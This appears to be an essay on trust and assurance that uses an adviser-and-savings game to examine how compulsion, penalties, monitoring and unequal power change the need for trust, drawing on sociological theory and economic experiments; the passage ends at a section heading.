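# How compulsion, unequal power and full information reduce the role of trust

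## What trust is and when it is needed

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone who is free to let you down, as a parent depends on a babysitter or a saver depends on whoever manages their account. The person who trusts, called the trustor, accepts the risk that the person they depend on, called the trustee, will cause them a loss. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and political theorists disagree a good deal about what trust consists of. They disagree much less that it is needed when the trustee has a choice and the trustor cannot be sure what the trustee will do.

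Trust should matter less when either circumstance is absent. If somebody compels the babysitter to behave, the saver can easily end the manager's career, or each party already knows everything that matters about the other, it is hard to see what trust still contributes. Stated this generally, the claim is close to a truism, but it becomes worth testing once it specifies what is supposed to shrink and for whom.

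Reliance, trust, assurance and trustworthiness are distinct, and reliance is the broadest. People rely on bridges and alarm clocks, and a prisoner relies on the guard for dinner without having agreed to. To trust is to rely on another agent willingly, accepting vulnerability because one expects that agent not to exploit it. Assurance is confidence based on the other agent's incentives. A passenger expects the taxi to reach the airport because the driver wants the fare, and would expect the same of a driver with no scruples. Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual disposition to do the entrusted thing when betrayal would benefit them.

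The chapter *Terms of trust* uses the image of a gap to distinguish trust from assurance. People can narrow the gap by making the risk less worrying, until self-interest is reason enough to cooperate, or they can leave the risk unchanged and bridge the gap through empathy, fairness or reciprocity. On this view, only bridging is trust. A deposit or an enforceable contract narrows the gap, so any confidence it produces is assurance.

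### Freedom and ignorance

Much of the modern discussion of trust draws on *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations*, a book that the sociologist Diego Gambetta edited in 1988 and Oxford's sociology department later put online. One of its chapters, *Trust and Political Agency* by the political theorist John Dunn (2000), treats trust as both a passion and a policy. The passion is the confident expectation that another free agent means well, which nobody can simply decide to have. The policy is a chosen way of handling other people's freedom over time, when the outcome is uncertain. Alice, for example, may feel no warmth towards her financial adviser and still adopt the policy of letting the adviser manage her money unsupervised.

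Dunn quotes Thomas Hobbes, who judged trust by behaviour. For Hobbes, a person who trusts someone to provide something doesn't look for another way to get it, and looking for one shows distrust. This test seems too strict, since it would count every insurance policy as a sign of distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less strict. It says the trustor must accept some vulnerability but may try to reduce it by monitoring or constraining the trustee, though perhaps only up to a point, after which more monitoring means less trust.

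In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes trust from confidence by whether people choose to take a risk. People walking down the street on a Sunday are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them. They have not weighed this danger against staying indoors; they neglect it because it is rare and because they would not know what else to do. Buying a used car or leaving a babysitter unsupervised takes trust, because one can refuse and forgo the benefit. People whose confidence is disappointed blame something outside themselves, while those whose trust is disappointed regret their own choice. Elections may turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for the winning side, but that trust reverts to confidence when voters conclude that voting changes nothing.

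Gambetta's own chapter, "Can We Trust Trust?", gives the definition that economists have used most. It defines trust as a particular level of the subjective probability that the trustor assigns to another agent performing some action. The trustor makes this estimate before they can monitor the action, or regardless of whether they will ever be able to, and the action affects what they themselves do. Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life* summarises this as a threshold point on a distribution of expectations about others, under ignorance or uncertainty. Bocconi FinTech Lab's *The role of trust in economics and finance* interprets the threshold as depending on a person's predisposition to trust and on circumstances such as how much they would lose if their trust were misplaced. The same commentary adds that somebody who could follow the other party's every step would have no need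 to trust.

Gambetta also argues that trust matters only when both sides have some choice. The trustee must be free to disappoint, and the trustor must be free enough to stay out of the relationship but constrained enough to find it attractive. If the trustee cannot betray, the trustor has nothing to estimate. A trustor who cannot stay out has no decision to make, so an estimate is no help and they can only hope. A trustor with very good alternatives would have no reason to take the risk.

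Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Georg Simmel described trust as a state between knowing and not knowing about another person. He saw it as a hypothesis about the person's future conduct that is firm enough to act on. Trusting someone would be unreasonable if we knew nothing about them, and we would not need to if we knew everything. More knowledge can therefore create trust, as when a stranger becomes an acquaintance, before eventually making it unnecessary. The American sociologists David Lewis and Andrew Weigert built on Simmel's account in 1985. They argued that evidence about the other person provides a basis for trust, but that people who trust go further than the evidence alone would warrant.

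### Alice and the adviser

In a game from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest and is considering letting an AI assistant manage it. Good management yields a profit of $50,000, which Alice and the company behind the assistant split evenly. The company could also instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. So far, it doesn't matter whether a person, a firm or a program manages the money. The possible outcomes, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

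| Alice | Adviser | Alice's gain | Adviser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| hands over her savings | is honest | 25 | 25 |
| hands over her savings | steals | −100 | 150 |
| declines | has nothing to decide | 0 | 0 |

How sure does Alice have to be? Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is honest. Handing over the savings brings 25 with probability *p* and costs 100 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it brings

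25*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 125*p* − 100.

Declining brings 0. The two are equal when 125*p* = 100, or *p* = 0.8. Alice should hand over her money if *p* is above this trust threshold and keep it if *p* is below. If nine advisers in ten are honest and she cannot tell them apart, she gains 12.5 on average by hiring one at random. If seven in ten are honest, she loses 12.5 on average.

In general, the threshold equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain. The sociologist James Coleman stated the same rule in terms of odds, saying that a person should place trust when the odds of good behaviour exceed the ratio of loss to gain. Here the ratio is 100 to 25, so Alice wants odds better than four to one. This assumes that she cares only about the average amount of money, and she would want better odds if she were more cautious.

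Luhmann argues that trust is possible only where the potential damage may exceed the advantage; otherwise the choice is ordinary calculation. In the formula, a loss larger than the gain means a threshold above one half, so his requirement restricts trust to cases where an even chance of honesty is not enough. Alice's case easily meets this requirement, but the restriction looks arbitrary as a definition. If the adviser could take only 20 of her savings, the threshold would fall to about 44%, yet Alice would still be risking theft and would still regret her choice if it happened.

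Now suppose the adviser cares only about money and will never deal with Alice again. By the time the adviser chooses, Alice has already handed over the savings, so the adviser is choosing between 25 for honesty and 150 for stealing. A promise of honesty made the day before changes neither amount, so a selfish adviser makes the promise and steals anyway. Alice can work this out, so she sets *p* to zero and declines.

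Formal analysis gives the same result. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kovařík and colleagues note that in every Nash equilibrium of this game, the adviser plans to defect with high probability and Alice walks away. Alice's threshold is an 80% chance of honesty, so a plan to steal one time in five is enough to keep her out, and an adviser whom nobody hires loses nothing by having such a plan. Both end up with 0 when both could have had 25. This loss comes from the missed deal, since theft would leave the total at 50, the same as honesty, and would only move 125 from Alice to the adviser.

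### Compulsion, power and knowledge

Each part of the argument about when trust matters less corresponds to a change in this game.

Compulsion can remove the adviser's option of stealing, or attach a penalty so large that the adviser would lose by stealing. Even a selfish adviser is then honest, and Alice can rely on the adviser without judging their character. John Locke held an old version of this idea. He thought keeping faith was the bond that made human society possible, but Dunn reports that he also thought people could depend on one another rationally and stably only if an avenging God stood ready to punish them. A believer who keeps a promise from fear of that punishment provides assurance rather than a reason for trust. *A Characterization of Trust and its Consequences* (Barbalet, 2006) similarly separates trust from control, because the trustor depends on the other person, who may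 still defect.

Unequal power has opposite effects on the two parties. If Alice is the adviser's only client and can ruin the business at will, she has little need to trust. If the adviser is the only one in town, Alice is the weaker party. Suppose that declining no longer leaves her at 0 but costs her 50, because savings kept at home lose value or attract burglars. She now compares 125*p* − 100 with −50, so her threshold drops from 80% to 40%. The adviser is no more honest than before, but Alice may now hand over her money even if she thinks the adviser is more likely than not to steal it. If declining costs her 100, the threshold is zero, and she hands over her money whatever she believes. This is forced reliance, which Gambetta does not count as trust because the trustor must be free enough to stay out.

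Dunn similarly doubts that the passion of trust was ever prominent between absolute rulers and their subjects, because their relations were so unequal. Rulers from Louis XIV to Stalin nevertheless claimed that their authority rested on their subjects' deep trust. Dunn attributes the European old regimes' emphasis on honesty and loyalty to intensive social discipline, not to "the spontaneous overflow of grateful hearts". Marxists, as he describes them, hold that exploitation rules out rational trust in principle. He finds this more convincing as an explanation of why trust is missing than as a promise that a just order would supply it. An equal footing may be necessary for well-founded trust but not enough to produce it.

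Full information removes Alice's uncertainty. If she knows what the adviser will do, *p* is either 1 or 0, and she no longer has to judge whether it exceeds 80%. In *Neither Friends nor Strangers*, Lorenz (2000) follows Albert Hirschman in tracing economists' long neglect of trust to their picture of the ideal market, in which many anonymous buyers and sellers have perfect information and social ties play no role. In the savings game, however, Alice knows every payoff and knows that the adviser is selfish. This knowledge makes trust unnecessary only by showing her that it would be a mistake, so the profitable deal collapses.

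### What "weakens" can mean

The claim that control or knowledge weakens trust may refer to any of four things. The first is the need for trust, which is how much depends on a choice that the trustee is free to make and the trustor cannot foresee. The second is the trust people feel. The third is trustworthiness, which is a quality of the trustee. The fourth is cooperation, meaning whether the exchange takes place and yields its benefits. These four often change together, but assuming that they must causes much confusion.

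The need for trust can fall even if people become no more trustworthy or trusting. Suppose Alice's bank lets her adviser place trades but never withdraw money. Alice now has far less reason to worry about theft, so she will probably go ahead, and cooperation rises. The adviser is no more honest than before, and Alice's opinion of the adviser need not change, since she has only learned about the bank's software.

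Many people can trust someone who is not trustworthy. Dunn observes that many people trusted Stalin as implicitly as they trusted a spouse or a favourite sibling. Such trust is useful to rulers because docile subjects need less surveillance and repression, and Dunn grants that the benefits may reach well beyond ruling circles. But the belief that a ruler is trustworthy can have good consequences and still be false. Dunn also holds that great social distance can sustain the feeling of trust as well as close familiarity does. If so, inequality does not always make people trust less.

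Trustworthiness may also change with the balance of power, even when nobody is compelled. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle describes work by Sakura Arai, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby in which people who thought others could walk away from them at any moment were more trustworthy and less inclined to punish. Nettle compares this to a competitive market, where a vendor who overcharges loses every customer at once, so customers can expect decent treatment from almost any vendor. People then need less trust even though others behave better. This good conduct may not be trustworthiness in the strict sense. If people behave well because a partner might leave, their partners have assurance, which should disappear when leaving becomes hard. If years of such dealings have made people decent by habit, the good conduct should last. These two explanations are hard to distinguish by comparing people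 according to how easily they think others could leave.

Finally, cooperation can survive without trustworthiness. In *The LL game*, Gambetta and Origgi (2012) examine exchanges they had repeatedly encountered in Italian public and private institutions. Two parties promise each other high-quality goods or services, and both deliver low quality. Outsiders call this cheating, but insiders rely on it. They do not resent the poor delivery, and they tend to pressure or avoid anyone who delivers what was promised. Both sides can break their word for years and remain content with the exchange. An experimenter would therefore detect the dishonesty only by comparing promises with deliveries, not by counting completed deals.

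### An estimate, an interest or an attitude

How much of the argument survives depends partly on what kind of thing trust is, and here the main theories part company.

Gambetta and Coleman define trust as an estimate of probability. This definition makes trust easy to model, and the 80% threshold is an application of it, but it complicates the claim about compulsion. A frightening enough penalty pushes Alice's estimate that the adviser will be honest close to 1, so if trust is that estimate, compulsion produces a great deal of trust. Someone who holds the probability view has to say instead that compulsion lowers the need for trust, or makes it irrelevant, because the penalty fixes the estimate regardless of what the adviser would freely choose. Gambetta's account supports this answer because it also requires that the trustee be free to disappoint, a condition that the estimate alone does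 not include.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people treat a risk from a person differently from other risks. The economist Iris Bohnet asked participants for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would take a gamble. Another person decided the outcome in one version, and chance decided it in the other. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, participants generally named 30 to 40% when chance decided and demanded far better odds when a person did. Bohnet reads the gap as a rough measure of betrayal aversion, the dislike of being let down by somebody as opposed to merely losing. If that is right, Alice should want more than 80% from an adviser, though 80% would satisfy her in a fair lottery with the same payoffs. A defender of the probability view can reply that betrayal just enlarges the loss. If being betrayed adds 25 to the loss, the loss becomes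 125 and the threshold 83%. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that the trustor cares about who caused the loss, which an estimate of frequency alone leaves out.

For the political scientist Russell Hardin, trust depends on the trustee's reasons for behaving well. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, the trustor expects good conduct because the trustee wants the relationship to last and so gains by looking after what matters to the trustor. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, meaning that the trustor's interests have become part of the trustee's. In a single round of the savings game there is no relationship to continue, so on Hardin's account there is no ground for trust. Over repeated rounds there may be. An honest adviser earns 25 each round, while a theft earns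 150 once and ends the relationship. An adviser who expects the arrangement to last at least six rounds on average, counting the present one, therefore does no worse by staying honest.

On Hardin's view, full information, unequal power and compulsion affect trust differently. Full information supports trust, because the better Alice understands the adviser's interest in keeping her as a client, the better founded her trust becomes. Unequal power seriously undermines trust, because an adviser with other clients waiting has little reason to value Alice. It makes the adviser less trustworthy, rather than merely making trust unnecessary. Compulsion is a borderline case, because an adviser who fears prison has an interest in being honest, but that interest has nothing to do with Alice. By the stricter vocabulary of *Terms of trust*, much of what Hardin describes would also be assurance, because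 it rests on self-interest.

The philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones take trust to be an attitude towards another person's goodwill. Baier, who was especially interested in dependence between unequals, pointed out that we can rely on people's fear, vanity or fixed habits without trusting them, and that we are disappointed when such reliance fails but betrayed when trust fails. Jones describes trust as optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, along with an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. On this account, compulsion leaves the least room for trust. An adviser under guard may behave perfectly without giving Alice any evidence of goodwill, and if she depends on the guards, her attitude is towards them rather than the adviser. Compulsion can therefore replace trust completely while cooperation continues.

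Of the views of trust, the goodwill view is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that full information reduces the role of trust. Simmel's dictum implies that two people who have been friends for forty years, and who do not doubt each other, have almost stopped trusting because they know so much. Most people would say that they trust each other completely. One can defend the dictum by replying that even old friends do not know everything the other will do, and that they rely on the friendship for the rest. Or one can accept that full trust is certainty about a person's goodwill, in which case only a different kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of the friend's incentives or exact future action, could make trust redundant.

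## How compulsion replaces trust, and what it costs

Someone who doubts a stranger's honesty can lock the door, ask for a deposit or threaten to call the police, and none of these requires an opinion about the stranger's character. Such compulsion can be a constraint, which removes the option to betray, or a sanction, which makes betrayal unprofitable.

*Is Trust Obsolete?* (Donath, 2021) treats constraints, sanctions and trust as different ways of gaining confidence. Donath's example is a house that stands empty for the day. Deadbolts and window gates keep burglars out. An alarm connected to the police station deters them by making arrest more likely. Or the owner may trust the neighbours, believing that they aren't the sort of people who break in, or that they value the relationship too much to risk it.

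Sanctions need surveillance, and usually an institution to carry out the punishment. An alarm, unlike a deadbolt, is useless unless somebody answers it. Sanctions also deter only people who believe in them. A burglar who doesn't know about the alarm will break in anyway, though the police may catch them afterwards. Fear of an all-seeing spirit, like Locke's avenging God, can prevent theft whether or not the spirit exists.

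Donath defines trust as a warm feeling about another person's intentions. Trust in this sense works by making honesty more rewarding. In the savings game, the adviser gains $125,000 more from theft than from honesty. A fine can cancel this advantage, and so can loyalty, if the adviser would rather forgo the $125,000 than let Alice down. But a fine also works on an adviser who has no loyalty.

Compulsion can include people whom trust would leave out. As a teenager, Donath hitch-hiked only with friends and had a few seconds to judge each car that stopped. Now she gets into strangers' cars alone at night, because a ride-hailing company knows who the driver is and where the car is going. Trust tends to favour people we know or resemble, and we often judge character badly, so she doesn't regard its decline as a pure loss. But some of the connection between driver and passenger is lost. Most ride-hailing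 passengers look at their phones, whereas hitch-hikers talk to their drivers, and some describe trusting a stranger as the most meaningful part of the trip.

### When theft stops paying

Suppose that someone detects a theft with probability *q* and then makes the adviser pay a penalty *F*. Theft now brings the adviser 150 − *qF* on average, while honesty still brings 25. A selfish adviser who cares only about the average has no reason to steal if

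25 ≥ 150 − *qF*, or *qF* ≥ 125.

The penalty must therefore grow as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters theft |
|---|---|
| 100% | $125,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 |
| 10% | $1,250,000 |
| 1% | $12,500,000 |

Once the condition holds, the deal goes ahead whichever adviser Alice hires. If the expected fine falls just short, a selfish adviser behaves exactly as if there were no penalty. The size of the fine alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it will prevent theft. If the authorities detect one theft in ten and the fine is a million dollars, *qF* is only 100, and theft still beats honesty by 25. Real advisers differ in how likely they think detection is and how much they dislike risk, so a fine that falls short would deter some of them.

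Large penalties are also hard to collect. If the adviser owns nothing except the stolen $150,000, no court can take more than that, and a fine of $10 million deters no better than a fine of $150,000. To deter the theft, the chance of detection then has to be at least 125/150, or about 83%. Someone must also prove the theft and find the money. If detection, proof and recovery each succeed half the time, the adviser pays in only one case in eight, and the penalty has to reach $1 million. Prison can punish an adviser who is unable to pay, which may be one reason theft is a crime as well as a breach of contract.

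A larger penalty cannot always make up for weak detection, because investigators sometimes punish honest people by mistake, and a larger penalty harms those people more. Suppose investigators catch half of all thieves but also punish one honest adviser in ten. An honest adviser now expects to earn 25 − 0.1*F* and a thief 150 − 0.5*F*, so the penalty must be at least 312.5 to deter theft. At that level an honest adviser expects to lose 6.25 by taking the job and would do better to turn it down. In this case, no penalty can both deter theft and keep honest advisers in business unless detection improves or false accusations become rarer.

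A sanction too weak to deter theft can still help Alice if the money goes to her. If she has a 50% chance of recovering her stolen savings, her average loss from theft falls from 100 to 50, and her trust threshold, the confidence she needs in the adviser, falls from 80% to 67%. She still has to trust the adviser, who is as tempted to steal as before.

### Ten good years under guard

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi also distinguished trust in a person's character from assurance based on what they would lose by behaving badly. He argued that close, stable groups mostly supply assurance, since members who cheat will suffer for it and can't easily leave. People in such groups may cooperate reliably with each other but still be wary of strangers, because they have had little practice judging who is trustworthy when cheating would go unpunished.

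If Alice's adviser faces a large enough penalty for mishandling her savings, she has assurance rather than trust. She may not notice the difference from day to day, because her savings are equally safe. It becomes apparent when the penalty is removed, because her assurance depended on it.

Suppose Alice believes that 70% of advisers would be honest without any penalty. That is below her 80% threshold, so she hires one only because the law deters theft completely. Her adviser behaves perfectly for ten years, and then the government repeals the law. A selfish adviser would have behaved just as well under the law, so she can't tell from the record which kind she has. Her estimate is still 70%, and she should take her money out.

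Suppose instead that the law had been weak, so that half of the selfish advisers would have stolen in the first year. Of every 100 advisers, 70 are honest and don't steal, and 15 are selfish but don't steal that year. After one good year, the chance that Alice's adviser is honest is 70/85, or 82%, which is enough for her to continue without the law. She learns more from one year under weak enforcement than from ten years under strong enforcement. Donath makes the same point about babysitters. Parents first stay at home while the sitter works, then go out for an hour, then for longer, because sitters can't show they are reliable without having a chance to let the parents down.

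Experiments suggest that people partly understand this. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1958 study by Lloyd Strickland in which participants played the supervisor of two fictitious subordinates. The subordinates completed similar tasks, but participants monitored one more than the other. Participants came to trust the less monitored subordinate more, presumably because they attributed the other's work to the monitoring.

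Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found something similar with contracts in 2002. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, people with binding contracts seem to have credited the contract for each other's cooperation instead of treating it as a sign of trustworthiness. Kuwabara, who studies reputation systems, draws on this and related work to argue that people become less trusting once strong enforcement is removed.

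Alice's arithmetic explains why ten years of compelled honesty should leave her estimate unchanged, but not why it should fall. If trust after a contract ends is lower than it would have been with no contract, there must be another cause. People might take the contract as a sign that others needed one, or they might stop paying attention to character while it is in force.

Schweitzer and colleagues found people making the opposite mistake. The researchers call cooperation "compliance" when the other party can see it and respond, and "trustworthiness" when the other party can't. In their first experiment, 182 participants played a repeated game in pairs. In each round, the trustor had five points and could pass any number of them to the trustee, who received four times as many and decided how many to give back. In monitored rounds, the trustor saw how many the trustee returned, but learned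 about the other rounds only after the experiment.

In four studies, trustees who knew in advance which rounds the trustor would monitor behaved well in those rounds and exploited the trustor in the others. Trustors didn't anticipate this, and took the good behaviour they had seen as evidence of good character. They kept passing points in rounds they couldn't monitor.

Strickland's supervisors discounted good behaviour under monitoring, while these trustors relied on it far too much, possibly because the supervisors had two workers to compare, which made the monitoring hard to overlook. The trustors had one partner and saw only that partner's best rounds. An employer who announces inspections in advance should expect to learn only how staff behave during inspections. If staff can't tell which days the employer will check, the days the employer sees are a fair sample of the rest.

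### Whether control makes people behave worse

So far the adviser's honesty has been fixed, and compulsion has only hidden it. Compulsion can also reduce that honesty, which is a more serious objection. In the best-known example, Bowles reports that parents were late to collect their children twice as often after day-care centres began fining latecomers, and that they stayed that way after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. On his reading, the fine had turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy, though he allows for other interpretations.

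*The Hidden Costs of Control*, by the economists Falk and Kosfeld (2006), reports the most influential laboratory test. One participant, the agent, had 120 units of money and decided how much to transfer to another, the principal. The principal received two units for each one transferred. The principal could leave the agent free to choose any amount or impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the experiment. Each version had between 134 and 144 participants. Every agent named two transfers, one in case the principal imposed the minimum and one in case the principal did not.

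A principal who imposes a minimum of 10 gains from some agents and may lose from others. Suppose each unit an agent gives is worth 2 to the principal. If an agent who would have given nothing now gives 10, the principal gains 20. If an agent who would have given 30 resents the minimum and gives only 15, the principal loses 30. With these invented figures, the principal gains overall only if more than six in ten agents are the kind who would have given nothing.

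When the minimum was 5 or 10, most of Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave less if the principal imposed it. Principals who did so earned significantly less on average, and most principals anticipated this and left the agent free. With a minimum of 20, the gains from selfish agents roughly balanced the losses from resentful ones. In another version, Falk and Kosfeld imposed a minimum of 10 on everyone, so the principal had no choice. The negative effect disappeared, which suggests that agents were reacting to the principal's decision to distrust them and didn't much mind the loss of freedom itself.

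Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, tested this result by repeating the versions of the game with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that some people give less when somebody controls them, but the loss was usually too small to significantly outweigh the benefit of control. In a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, the same participants said that control would reduce their motivation, much as the original participants had. When the researchers ran the game with 228 people whose pay didn't depend on their choices, the loss did outweigh the benefit.

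People seem, then, to object to control more in principle than when their own money is at stake, which is a reason to be careful with surveys of employees. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, an earlier version of the work with three repetitions in Germany and Italy, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) found that German students with economics training resented control more than Italian students with similar training. They suspected that the strong original result depended a good deal on who took part. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) still described the evidence from different countries as mixed.

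Whereas the minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's game was a constraint, *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) tested a sanction. The researchers recruited 238 students at the University of Bonn and paired each investor with an anonymous trustee for a single game. Both started with ten units. The investor could send any part of theirs and stated how much they would like back. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one of the two conditions, the investor could also announce beforehand that the trustee would lose four units for returning less than the desired amount.

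| | No fine available | Investor threatens a fine | Investor could threaten but doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Returned, as share of tripled amount | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened a fine finished with 9.2 units on average, less than the 10 they would have had by sending nothing. Those who could have threatened a fine but chose not to earned the most. They had also sent more, and people tend to repay generosity, so the raw comparison overstates the benefit of not threatening. After controlling for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that the threat reduced the amount returned by about 4.6 units. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the group that refrained had only 15 pairs.

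When the request would have left the investor no better off than the trustee, threatening a fine made no significant difference. When the investor wanted the larger share, trustees returned 60% of the tripled amount without a threat and 22% with one, and nearly half of those threatened gave back nothing. Trustees apparently minded the fine mainly when investors used it greedily. When the experimenters showed a second group of investors how trustees had responded, 34 out of 50 threatened the fine anyway, perhaps because they wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves.

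The fine was too small to deter a selfish trustee, so these results do not show that penalties in general destroy trustworthiness. The investors who threatened a fine had requested about two-thirds of the tripled amount, or some 14 units, but a trustee who kept everything lost only four. To deter a selfish trustee, the fine had to be more than three times as large. At its actual size, it could offend generous trustees without stopping selfish ones. Falk and Kosfeld's minimums of 5 and 10 out of 120 were weak in the same way.

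Alice could make this mistake. Suppose 85 advisers in 100 are honest by nature, and she gains 6.25 on average without any penalty. She then adds a penalty too small to meet the condition. The 15 selfish advisers still steal, and one in ten of the others takes offence and decides to steal too. The share of honest advisers drops to 76.5%, which is below her threshold, and her average gain becomes a loss of about 4.4. A sufficient penalty would have made theft unprofitable for the offended advisers as well. By this reasoning, weak compulsion can be worse than either strong compulsion or none.

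Even a well-enforced rule can push bad behaviour somewhere else. Economists observed this in 2018 and 2020 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers hire people for small online tasks. They paid 693 American workers a flat dollar each to go through 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. For each picture, they had to declare whether it was readable and, if it was, extract five pieces of information. For a second set of 20 pictures, about half the workers kept the same terms. The others learned that they would lose their pay if they declared more than eight unreadable.

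The economists had deliberately chosen a rule that was easy to get round, since a lazy worker could call every picture readable and type in nonsense. Controlled workers did skip fewer readable pictures, so an employer who looked only at the number skipped would have thought the rule a success. But these workers also made about 17% more errors, and control lowered their total of correct pictures by 5.5%. Workers who had spent little time on the first set hardly changed. The drop came from those who had taken trouble when nobody was checking. Their output fell by 8.7%, and the drop was larger for harder pictures.

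Employees differ in how they respond to less monitoring. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a field experiment with 768 employees of an American telemarketing company, who phoned potential donors. According to Ploner and colleagues' summary, a significant share of the employees took advantage when the company monitored them less, but an appreciable share did not. An employer with such a mixed staff loses something whether it monitors them more or less, and which loss is larger depends on the mix.

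### Coercive and legitimate authority

In most of these experiments, the person who controls also profits from the control. Governments are different, at least when they collect taxes for schools and hospitals. Psychologists who study taxpayers have tried to separate two kinds of power. Coercive power is the ability to detect and punish. Legitimate power comes from the authority's accepted position and expertise, the information it gives out, and people's identification with it. Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler (2015), in *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, argue that an authority can have either kind alone or both together.

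They also distinguish two kinds of trust. Implicit trust is automatic, like that of a taxpayer who has never had trouble with the tax office and doesn't think about it. Reason-based trust comes from weighing the office's competence and intentions. On their theory, coercion damages implicit trust, because people who face a strict audit learn that the office suspects them and start thinking about what they could get away with. The theory also holds that legitimate power gives people reasons to trust. Field studies offer some support for looking beyond fines, since audits and fines have had weaker effects in the field than in the laboratory, and have sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

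Hofmann, Hartl and colleagues (2017), in *Authorities' Coercive and Legitimate Power*, tested the theory in four experiments with 720 students in total. Three concerned taxes in an invented country called Chomland, and the fourth concerned an insurance claim. In the first, participants owed 40% of their income and faced a 15% chance of an audit. Anyone caught evading had to pay the evaded tax plus a fine of the same amount. This threat is very weak by the deterrence condition. Someone who evades 100 keeps it 85% of the time and otherwise ends up 100 worse off than an honest taxpayer, so evasion gains 70 on average. A purely selfish taxpayer who wasn't afraid of risk would have declared nothing.

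The researchers varied how they described the tax office, for example as known for lenient or harsh sanctions. Coercive power made participants see the relationship as hostile and say that they would pay because they had to. Legitimate power increased reason-based trust and willingness to cooperate voluntarily. Unexpectedly, it also increased the feeling of having to pay. This makes sense, because an office that gives good advice is probably also good at finding evaders.

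Of the attitudes Hofmann and colleagues measured, only reason-based trust helped explain why power made people intend to cooperate. Students stated these intentions about an imaginary country, but in the tax experiments, intentions matched actual payments fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6. The finding about trust fits the behaviour of trustees in Bonn, who punished greedy requests and largely tolerated fair ones. People seem to have less reason to resent a penalty when they accept its purpose.

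### The parts that no rule covers

Alice may still need to trust her adviser even if the penalty is large enough, detection is good, and the adviser bears her no grudge. This is because a penalty can apply only to conduct that somebody has described in advance and can later prove.

Fehr and Rockenbach point out that people can rarely settle every detail of a transaction beforehand, and that courts often can't establish who broke an agreement. If Alice's bank blocks withdrawals, for instance, the adviser can still put her savings in a poor fund that pays a commission. If that would cost her 10 instead of 100, her threshold falls from 80% to 10/35, or about 29%, but she still has to believe that the adviser is reasonably likely to choose well. Stricter rules may not help, because a ban on all funds that pay commissions could exclude the best one, and no contract can usefully require an adviser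 to think hard.

The workers on Mechanical Turk used this kind of discretion when they skipped fewer pictures and made more mistakes. People can also use it to help each other, and the wording of an agreement may encourage this. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Norms and Contracting* (Kessler and Leider, 2012), participants made simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to do what was best for both. Kessler and Leider argue that the handshake works by setting a norm for the relationship, which people dislike breaking. Selfish players would have ignored it, so good contracts seem to draw on the same goodwill that a badly designed penalty can spoil.

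Compulsion also requires someone to enforce it. Suppose a regulator enforces the penalty on Alice's adviser, who is selfish and knows whether the regulator takes bribes. If the regulator is honest, theft is unprofitable. If the regulator is corrupt, the adviser will pay any bribe that leaves the adviser with more than 25, and so can afford to offer almost 125. Alice gains 25 if the regulator is honest and loses 100 if not. She therefore needs to be 80% sure that the regulator is honest, the same confidence she needed in the adviser when there was no regulator.

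Alice may still be better off, because a regulator is often easier to judge than an adviser. One regulator oversees thousands of advisers and leaves a long public record, and she can share the work of judging it with everyone else who depends on it. People's existing trust in an authority also affects how well its penalties work. Hofmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which power produced more cooperation in trusting surroundings than in distrustful ones, and experiments in which people judged free-riders more harshly when a trusted authority punished them. People who think the enforcer is corrupt may see the same fine as extortion.

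Alice can also ask for a second overseer. If she is 60% sure that each is honest, and the adviser has to corrupt both to get away with theft, the chance that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. That is enough for her to hand over her savings, even though she wouldn't rely on either overseer alone. But the calculation assumes that corruption in one overseer doesn't make corruption in the other more likely. If both answer to the same minister, who can be bribed, the second overseer adds nothing and the chance is 60% again.

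## Why unequal power makes promises hard to believe

Alice turned to a regulator because she could do little to punish a dishonest adviser herself. If she owned the largest bank in town, she could call in the adviser's business loan or hire a replacement the same day. That power would deter dishonesty as a penalty does, so she would have little need to trust the adviser.

When the person being trusted is much stronger than the person trusting them, trust becomes more necessary and harder to justify. An adviser can promise Alice anything if she has no way to punish a broken promise. The stronger party often has the advantage both when trusting and when being trusted. An employer who can dismiss people at will hardly needs to trust a new worker, but the worker has to trust the employer to pay wages at the end of the month.

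### What the adviser earns without Alice

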